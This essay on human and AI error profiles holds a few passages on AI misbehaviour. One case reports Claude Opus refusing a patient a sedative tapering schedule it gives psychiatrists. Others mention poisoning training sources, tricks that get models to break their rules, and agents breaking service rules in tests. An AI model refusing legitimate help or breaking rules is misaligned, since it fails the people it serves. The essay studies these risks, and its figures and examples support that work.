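# Average accuracy and rare, severe errors when comparing human and AI decisions

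## What a comparison of averages leaves out

Average accuracy is the share of all decisions that a decision-maker gets right, counting each decision equally. It is the usual measure for comparing people with artificial intelligence (AI) systems at jobs such as reading scans, driving cars or picking out targets. It also supports the argument that if a machine errs less often than people do, it should decide alone, because leaving decisions to people leads to more mistakes.

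The stakes are highest in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The person who activates it cannot know in advance exactly whom it will strike, or when. Simple versions have existed for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US policy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun and the Patriot air-defence system among them. Those systems follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace after an accident. Newer systems learn their rules from data, and ARI worries that they will spread from air defence into cities and ground combat.

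That spread has begun. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which AI guided a group of drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones were searching for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. A single strike is not enough to estimate an error rate for that drone or any other.

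According to a question-and-answer sheet from the ICRC, proponents of autonomous weapons say engineers could program them to act more cautiously and accurately than people, which would spare civilians. Critics answer that such weapons will always lack the judgement that lawful force requires, and that the harm to people will probably be much greater. Even the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, an opinion piece opposing these weapons, ranks "AI will make fewer mistakes" among the two best arguments for them.

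### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the strongest military version of the claim. In his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots could come to act more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Much of his case rests on how soldiers behave, and his main evidence is a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

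Arkin also gives six reasons why robots might eventually do better:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is doubtful.
- Its sensors may come to outperform human eyes and ears, for instance with radar that penetrates walls.
- Engineers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgement.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
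- It can combine more information, faster, before firing.
- In a mixed unit it could record and report abuses, and its presence alone might restrain the soldiers around it.

In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that if robots came to obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, using them would save innocent lives and might even be a moral imperative. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's earlier claim that precision-guided munitions were a moral imperative in cities.

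Arkin expected success "not soon and not easily", and his laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation. Nobody had worked out how a machine could tell fighters from civilians on the spot, or recognise someone who is out of the fight. Arkin (2015) would confine the weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states. They would operate alongside soldiers and have a human override, which lets a person replace the machine's decision with another. He supported a moratorium in the meantime and said he was not averse to a ban if the goal of fewer civilian casualties proved out of reach. People who argue that the machine should decide alone take his premise but drop most of his conditions.

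The survey behind the premise measured misconduct and attitudes only among humans, and there was no robot to compare them with. More importantly here, Arkin's test is whether robots outperform soldiers overall, and none of his six reasons concerns what happens when many robots go wrong at once. He lists cybersecurity among the objections but says he has answered it elsewhere.

Soldiers' errors don't always come from cruelty or panic. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos accepts that an AI system that flagged contradictions between the feeds might have changed the outcome.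 He still opposes giving a machine the decision in close ground combat because he thinks AI computes and does not judge, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

The objection that machines lack judgement seems an incomplete answer to Arkin. If machines without judgement did kill fewer civilians, the harm from their lack of judgement would have to be of a kind that an error count does not measure. A better reply would be to accept that the machine has a lower error rate and examine how its remaining errors are distributed.

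### What the same average can hide

Suppose two guards make the same number of decisions in a year, and each makes ten mistakes. One delays ten harmless lorries, while the other delays nine and lets in a bomb. Their average accuracy is the same, but the second guard is less safe because letting in a bomb is a far more serious mistake than delaying a lorry.

Human and AI decision-makers differ in their error profiles: how often they err, how much harm the errors do, which cases the errors fall on and whether they occur together. Tail risk is the part of the profile that covers the probability and size of the worst losses a decision-maker can cause. One source of tail risk is a shared fault, a single flaw that makes many copies of a system, or many people, go wrong together. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that a fleet of autonomous weapons might fail less often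 than weapons under human control and still cause a catastrophe, because identical systems are likely to carry the same flaw.

Average accuracy on a set of cases predicts future performance only if future cases resemble that set. An enemy who has found an image or a manoeuvre that fools the machine can use it repeatedly, and the old average is then a poor predictor of the machine's performance.

### Why machine errors differ in kind

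There are reasons to expect machines and people to have different error profiles even when their average accuracy is the same. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) accept that AI may beat the average human at a given task. Their argument is about the errors AI still makes, and it starts from how a machine-learning model is made.

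Such a model is a mathematical function that engineers fit to examples. They choose a flexible form, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters until its outputs are close to the known answers. For a task such as sorting vehicles into "threat" and "no threat", the model estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, where x might be the pixels of an image. The fit is usually good where training examples are plentiful, but where they are sparse, the data don't constrain the function, and it still returns an answer, often with high confidence. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that then has to interpret landscapes in Russia or Germany.

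Developers normally measure a model's accuracy on examples they set aside from its training data. The published average therefore comes mostly from the kinds of cases the model handles best.

Stadelmann and colleagues show the effect with a riddle about a surgeon who, the text states outright, is a boy's father. When asked how the surgeon is related to the boy, a language model answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A similar riddle, common on the web, relies on people assuming that surgeons are men, and its correct answer is "mother." The model gave the likely answer to that more common riddle. The source of the error matters more than whether newer models still make it, because every copy of that model had the same training and a second copy would have been a poor check on the first.

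Their military example is hypothetical but follows the same pattern. A system ranks a site as a probable target because its features match hostile activity in earlier conflicts. But the site became a civilian supply point after the period covered by the training data, so the recommendation is wrong even though the match is statistically sound. An officer who knows the area might catch the error.

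They also give a calculation from industrial inspection, where a model classifies single images with 95% accuracy but some items need up to 30 images. For an item with 30 images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. This assumes that errors on different images are independent. If the model instead misclassified either all 30 images of an item or none of them, only 5% of these items would contain an error, but all 30 images of those items would be misclassified. Accuracy per image is 95% in both cases.

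Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, add that society has designed its safeguards for human error. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. People also tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, where they often say "I don't know." The language models of early 2025 made mistakes across all subjects, with no drop in confidence to warn the user. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that the contrast has limits. Rewording a question can change people's answers in opinion polls as well as a model's answers, and some of the tricks that get models to break their rules are the same ones con artists use on people.

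Their finding that one model's mistakes are scattered across subjects is compatible with a shared fault, because copies of that model can make the same mistakes on the same inputs. A thousand copies may all fail on a case on which people would have disagreed.

Stadelmann and colleagues also expect opponents to provoke errors deliberately, such as by planting false material in the open sources that military systems learn from, or by staging patterns that a model will misread. These arguments are all based on how the technology works. They give good grounds for expecting machine errors to differ from human ones, but they don't measure how often those errors occur or how much harm they do. Errors that differ from human ones are also not necessarily worse. A person can catch a machine's mistake because the two tend to fail on different cases, although Stadelmann and colleagues warn that reviewers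 under time pressure drift into approving whatever they see.

### A thousand checkpoints

In a hypothetical example, an army has 1,000 checkpoints and makes 100 decisions a month at each about whether an approaching vehicle is a threat, or 100,000 decisions in all. Human guards get 3% of them wrong, and a mistake at one checkpoint does not make a mistake at another more likely. An AI system that runs the same software at every checkpoint gets 1% wrong in an ordinary month. In one month out of a hundred, however, a shared fault makes half its decisions wrong.

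The guards make an average of 0.03 × 100,000 = 3,000 errors a month. Because their errors are independent, chance variations largely cancel out across so many decisions. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much monthly totals vary around the average, is √(100,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 54 errors. Even in a very bad month, the guards make only about 3,150 errors.

For the AI, the average has to combine the two kinds of month:

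0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 990 + 500 = 1,490 errors.

| | Human guards | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97% | 98.5% |
| Average errors per month | 3,000 | 1,490 |
| Errors in a typical month | about 3,000 | about 1,000 |
| Errors in the worst month of a hundred | roughly 3,150 | 50,000 |

On average, the AI makes half as many errors as the guards. An army that switched to it would be better off in 99 months out of 100. In the remaining month, it would suffer about sixteen times as many errors as the guards make in their worst month, and that month would account for a third of all the AI's errors over the hundred months.

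The table favors the guards by assuming that they err independently. Arkin's own evidence shows that real people do not. Soldiers in the survey committed more violations after losing a member of their team, and angry soldiers were about twice as likely to behave unethically. An unclear order could also mislead guards at many checkpoints on the same day. Human errors may therefore have a heavier tail than the table shows. The AI's figures are invented too, and a real system's fault might be rarer, milder or more frequent.

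### The facts that would settle it

The table counts every error equally, however much harm it causes. A wrong decision at a checkpoint might delay a driver for ten minutes, kill a family or let a bomb through. If the AI's ordinary mistakes mostly caused delays and its fault mostly led to shootings, the gap between 1,490 and 3,000 would be very weak evidence of which system hurts fewer people.

The comparison also depends heavily on the probability of the fault. The AI has the better average when the fault occurs in one month in a hundred. If it occurred in slightly more than one month in 25, the AI would have the worse average too, and there would be no trade-off.

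The number of wrong decisions also depends on how soon someone notices the fault. The figure of 50,000 assumes that the fault lasts a whole month. If someone recognised it and shut the system down after a day, it would cause about 1,700 wrong decisions. If the guards had stopped checking the screen, or the wrong answers looked plausible, it might continue for the full month.

Finally, someone has to decide how much worse a disaster is than scattered errors of the same total. Fifty thousand wrong decisions in one month could overwhelm hospitals or restart a war, while the same number spread over four years might do neither. A planner who cares only about the total will treat the two cases alike, but one who fears the worst month more could use a measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a stated share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Better data would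 narrow their disagreement, but they could still choose differently even if they agreed on every number in the table.

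## Counting errors by the harm they do

The checkpoint table gave a ten-minute delay and a dead family the same weight. To correct that, an analyst can list the kinds of error a decision-maker makes, estimate how often each occurs and give each a severity, a number for the harm it does. The expected harm of one decision is then

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … = Σ pᵢsᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the decision results in an error of type i, and sᵢ is the severity of that error.

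This example uses the same 100,000 checkpoint decisions but leaves out the month with the shared fault, so the guards get 3% wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong. The breakdown below is invented. A needless delay has a severity of 1, and each of the two grave errors has a severity of 100.

| Error | Severity | Guards' errors | Guards' harm | AI's errors | AI's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a harmless vehicle | 1 | 2,950 | 2,950 | 900 | 900 |
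| Shooting at a harmless vehicle | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Letting an attacker through | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 7,950 | 1,000 | 10,900 |

The AI makes a third as many errors as the guards, but its average error is about four times as bad, so it does 37% more harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write the same sum as the probability of a violation times its average severity. For the guards that is 0.03 × 2.65, or about 0.08 per decision, and for the AI it is 0.01 × 10.9, or about 0.11.

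The sum requires a frequency for every row, which is hard to estimate for failures too rare to have appeared in tests. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of errors, so that ninety attackers do exactly ninety times the damage of one.

### Wrongful action, wrongful inaction and the choice of scale

Delaying or shooting at a harmless driver is a wrongful action, while letting an attacker through is a wrongful inaction. A tally of civilians shot at the checkpoints would favour the AI by 10 to 40, but it would leave out the attackers let through, who account for most of the AI's harm. Arkin's first argument for robots was that they can hold fire when identification is doubtful. A robot that held fire too readily would similarly shoot fewer drivers but allow more people to be killed behind the checkpoint.

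The result depends on how the planner scores that inaction. If only some of the attackers who get through go on to do damage, the planner might lower the severity from 100 to 50. The guards' total then falls to 7,450 and the AI's to 6,400, which makes the AI the safer choice. The two totals are equal at a severity of about 63.

A scale can also be too narrow to make much difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a test of AI answers about building rules, with weights of 3 for life-safety questions, 2 for compliance and 1 for everything else. The 150 questions had a total weight of 386. With weights this close together, the weighting could raise a system's error rate by at most 17%, even if the system failed only life-safety questions (3 × 150/386 = 1.166). It moved error rates by about 4%. If the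 two grave errors at the checkpoint had a severity of 3, the AI would win by 1,200 to 3,100.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Real systems with the same error rate can make errors of very different severity. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. AI judges and human raters graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). Wang then borrowed a formula from earthquake research:

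log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − bm

Here N is the number of errors with severity m or worse, and a small b means that this number falls slowly as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but each extra point of severity cut DeepSeek's number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 (b = 0.655) and Ministral's by a factor of about 13 (b = 1.122). Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b.

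Wang's scale measures how wrong an answer is, which is only loosely related to harm. A slightly wrong drug dose could hurt someone, while an invented book title probably won't. The ranking of models is also sensitive to the number of grades. When Wang merged the nine grades into five, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one.

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to measuring consequences. They had experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They then asked other experts to grade how bad GPT-5's work was on the tasks where it lost to the professional. About 3% of these failures were catastrophic, meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Roughly another 26% were unfit for use. The most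 common grade was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

GPT-5 beat the professional 39% of the time, so catastrophic failures made up at most about 2% of all its work. Even that small share could decide whether the model is worth using. A professional's work on a task cost $361 on average, and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar. If a firm used GPT-5's work unchecked and 2% of it was catastrophic, an average loss of $18,000 per catastrophe would cancel the saving. This assumes that professionals never make such mistakes, but the study did not grade their failures to check. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes.

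### Reliability in AI agents

The stakes rise when a model can act as well as answer, for instance by moving or deleting files. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure four properties of such agents separately from accuracy:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. One that succeeds 60% of the time at every task scores 0.04, with the same accuracy. They also check whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
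- **Robustness** is how much accuracy survives when a tool fails, data arrive in a new format or a user rewords the request.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety** combines how often the agent breaks a rule, such as never changing a booking without permission, with how much harm the breach could do.

The overall reliability score averages the first three and excludes safety. Otherwise, an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well.

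Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant tasks and airline customer service. Accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Consistency remained low. Most models handled broken tools well, yet many still did worse when someone rephrased an instruction. The models' confidence came to match their success rate more closely, but on the general tasks it became no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

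Safety also improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules in customer service. Their most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and high-severity breaches were rare. These results therefore don't support a claim that more accurate agents do more harm. They are also weak evidence about catastrophes, because the customer-service test had only 26 tasks and the severity weights run from 0.25 to 1, so a task with a grave breach counts no more than four tasks with minor ones.

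### Harm by omission in medical advice

NOHARM, a benchmark of AI medical advice, provides a much fuller harm table that covers people as well as machines. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. The researchers selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered them so that nobody could identify the patients. They then wrote ten variants of each, changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 cases.

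The original cases include 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, from ordering a blood test to sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Actions rated from 4 to 6 are uncertain and have no harm grade. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians graded it that way.

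In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and bringing in her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

Researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. If a doctor had followed the advice exactly and added nothing, up to 24.6% of cases would have had potential for severe harm, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, so a safety check that looked only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them. The clinical tools did better than the general models. The researchers also scored a "do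 nothing" baseline, with no advice, and it carried more potential harm than any of the language models.

These are ratings of potential harm, and no patient was involved. The AI grader often recorded an omission when an answer implied a step without stating it, and many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up. The true share of dangerous omissions may therefore be lower than 80%.

The comparison with physicians comes from a randomised trial of 101 generalists in the United States. Each worked through two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored physicians and models by the same rubric, which combined the share of their advice that was appropriate with the share of all appropriate advice that they gave. Mild, moderate and severe items had weights of 1, 8 and 24.

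Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still below the leading models working alone. In cases where they used the AI, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, the combined answers would have outscored both their own and GPT-5.4's, so the physicians contributed something the model lacked.

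The physicians still did not come out ahead here when errors were weighted by harm. This seems to count against the assumption that machines are more accurate but people's errors are less severe. However, the score rewards correct advice as well as penalising harm, and it may favour a model that lists everything over a physician who leaves out what seems obvious.

### Who decides how bad an error is

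A plain count of errors also weights them by severity, because it gives every error a severity of 1. Using a plain count therefore doesn't avoid the objection that severity scores are opinions.

Physicians still disagree about how severe a harm is. NOHARM's physicians were "concordant" on 95.5% of the options they judged appropriate or inappropriate, but that standard allows ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same option, which correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm. Averaging several ratings improves reliability. In Wang's study, it rose from 0.66 for a single rater to 0.85 for the average of three, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

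Agreement between raters does not show that they are using a good scale. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) scored harmful advice and harmful omissions separately, using cases written so that caution conflicted with helpfulness. In one case, a patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Claude Opus would not give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, although it gave one when the request came from a psychiatrist. It did warn the patient against stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get a temporary prescription.

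Whether such an answer counts as harmful depends heavily on the rubric. Across the benchmark, an AI grader following a physician's protocol found harm by omission in 551 answers, and a second AI grader found none in 477 of them. Gringras traces the gap to the second grader's rubric, which gives a low harm score to any refusal that points the patient to usable help. Two physicians who applied that rubric agreed with the second grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, so they would have missed the same kind of harm.

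AI graders can also underrate the most severe cases. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, three AI judges each matched the reference grades more than 85% of the time, but all three under-graded every case in the worst category, where an attack escalates through a chain of actions. In a harm table, grading errors matter most in that category.

A planner can't remove judgement from the scores but can publish the table and try other weights. NOHARM uses weights of 1, 8 and 24, partly because nearby weights gave almost the same ranking of systems. This makes the ranking stable, though it could still be wrong. At the checkpoint, the break-even severity for a missed attacker is 63, so a planner who puts it somewhere between 50 and 100 has no clear answer. One who is confident that it exceeds 63 can choose the guards.

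Raters also weigh factors outside the system's task. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants image sequences in which a simulated AI had missed some of the people near a railway. Participants knew that the system's only job was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, yet where people stood relative to the tracks influenced their ratings most. This distorts an audit of the detector alone, but a harm table needs this information, provided that raters also consider position when judging a human driver's misses.

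Hiding who made an error is the safest way to ensure that graders judge it by its harm. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a study of AI answers to radiology questions, three radiologists graded the severity of wrong answers without knowing how the models had performed. Investigators could likewise grade a mistaken shot without knowing whether a soldier or a machine fired it, since the harm to the person hit is the same. Wrongful inaction would be harder to score, because an army may never learn that a guard let an attacker pass unless an attack follows.

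## Estimating errors too rare to appear in tests

Testing can fill in the rows of a harm table for common harms, such as needless delays. For a disaster, the only evidence may be a long record without one, which gives only an upper limit on how often the disaster might occur.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% ceiling is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

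(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public safety test, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. The same test result is also consistent with a true rate of zero.

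Most systems fail in testing, but they may also fail in ways that testing has not yet revealed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for calculating an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of unsafe failure. The bound is updated during testing, and developers can stop once it drops below their chosen threshold. The method still requires independent test inputs from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use.

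### Twelve clean months at the checkpoints

The AI in the checkpoint example has a shared fault that occurs in one month out of a hundred. An army that tried the AI for a year would have about an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of not seeing the fault. In that case, it would record an error rate of 1% for the AI, compared with 3% for the guards.

The true long-run average is 5,000 fault-related errors per million decisions. That is 2,000 times the ceiling of 2.5 per million that the rule of three gives for the system's 1.2 million decisions. The army might still think this evidence was overwhelming because the system had made so many decisions.

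The army has used the wrong n. The fault is either present or absent for the whole month, so that month's 100,000 decisions count as one trial, and a year provides twelve. With so few trials, the approximation 3/n is slightly too high, and the exact ceiling is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%.

If the fault struck in 22% of months, the AI would average about 11,800 errors a month, nearly four times the guards' 3,000. The army would need six years without the fault to rule out a rate high enough to make the AI's average worse than the guards'. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 months without the fault, or almost 25 years. Adding checkpoints would not shorten the wait, because they would run the same software.

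Another way to judge a clean record is by how much it should change someone's mind. An AI with the fault has an 89% chance of a clean year, and one without it is certain to have one. An army that began with even odds on the fault should therefore still put its probability at 47% after a clean year. Kaur does the same calculation for a 520-prompt test. A clean result cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. It cuts the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by a factor of only about 1.3.

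Even twelve trials may be too high a count. If cold weather triggers the fault, twelve months of testing in a warm region provide very little evidence about it. Real failures also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues reanalysed how often Waymo's test cars dropped out of autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. The rate seemed to be falling, but after they allowed for clustering, the trend was indistinguishable from zero.

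It can be hard to determine n from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, which cannot be counted as the same number of independent trials. When a developer reports 0% without giving the number of trials or a rounding rule, some failures may still have occurred.

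A better test would try to trigger the fault. Kaur describes, as an example, a test that provokes failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Passing it once supports the conclusion that a system is safe as strongly as a clean run on roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts supports a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1%. But testers have to guess what might trigger the fault, and an opponent may guess correctly before they do.

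### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

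Butler and Finelli examined several ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. According to a curve fitted to those figures, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but bugs would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

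Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours. But the teams might have made the same mistake, causing their versions to fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would then have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might take this as proof that the versions were independent.

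Faster testing helps in some cases. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the wait drops to about 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time. An AI that screens vehicles could fall in between, since an army could replay recorded footage faster than real time. The replay would reveal a fault only if the footage contained what triggers it.

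Engineers can also prove part of a program correct and test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covered all but a thousandth of the inputs, about three million failure-free runs on the remainder would be enough. A proof requires a precise statement of what counts as correct, which is hard to write for a judgement such as whether a vehicle is a threat.

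A failure rate of one in a billion is a standard for aircraft that nobody applies to soldiers. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish more modest failure rates. Under their argument, an army could still learn from trials, but it couldn't use feasible ones to support a claim of near-perfection.

### How far a car has to drive

Driving is a better subject for this calculation because the human failure rate is known fairly well. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

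Showing that they are better takes much longer. For this Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the car's. The figure 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the cars are 20% safer, λ₁ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n comes to about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. If they are only 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles, because the gap between the rates is squared in the formula. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles to show.

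These figures are based only on the car's mileage, as if nothing else were known about it. A reply on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that no company would build such a car without many precautions, so the question should be how much driving adds to the confidence people already had. This is a fair correction, though strong claims remain hard to prove, as the reply acknowledges. How confident people are after a safe driving record still depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand.

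### What Waymo's record now covers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven much of the distance that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical to cover before release. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
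|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Fatal crash | not reported separately | not reported separately | too few miles to test |

The injury result is very solid because it rests on about 180 Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. It has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction when Waymo had driven only 7.1 million miles. Waymo produces these comparisons itself, but it takes its crash data from mandatory reports to the US road-safety regulator, and other researchers can download and check them.

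The serious-injury result is also strong, even with only about three Waymo crashes, because human drivers would have had about 58. Some narrower comparisons are less certain. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, and the difference was not statistically significant. The size of Waymo's advantage also varied by crash type. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections against an expected 404, but its advantage in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, at 88 against 169.

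Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have slightly more than a 5% chance of causing none and about a 20% chance of causing at most one. Even with no deaths, Waymo would therefore fall just short of the 95% standard, which requires 275 million miles without a death, and a single death would put it much further short. This is only a rough guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

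In an earlier update, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1.2. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had no serious crashes about 30% of the time.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get little snow. The comparison also combines miles driven by many versions of the software, and Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about one version may no longer hold after a change. People fail to report many crashes, and the airbag and serious-injury figures are not corrected for this, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

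The record is good evidence about ordinary crashes, most of which happen one at a time. It is much weaker evidence about a fault that all the cars share, for the same reason that a million decisions at the checkpoints were weak evidence. A bad update that stopped or misled every car would be a single event, so the 271 million miles driven earlier do not count as 271 million separate tests of how likely it is.

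### Forecasting from near misses

Researchers may be able to detect the risk of a rare failure before it happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query will produce a particular bad behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request almost every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts, and a single refusal would not reveal that chance. Researchers can estimate it by repeating the query many times or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer.

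The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to find the score that one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

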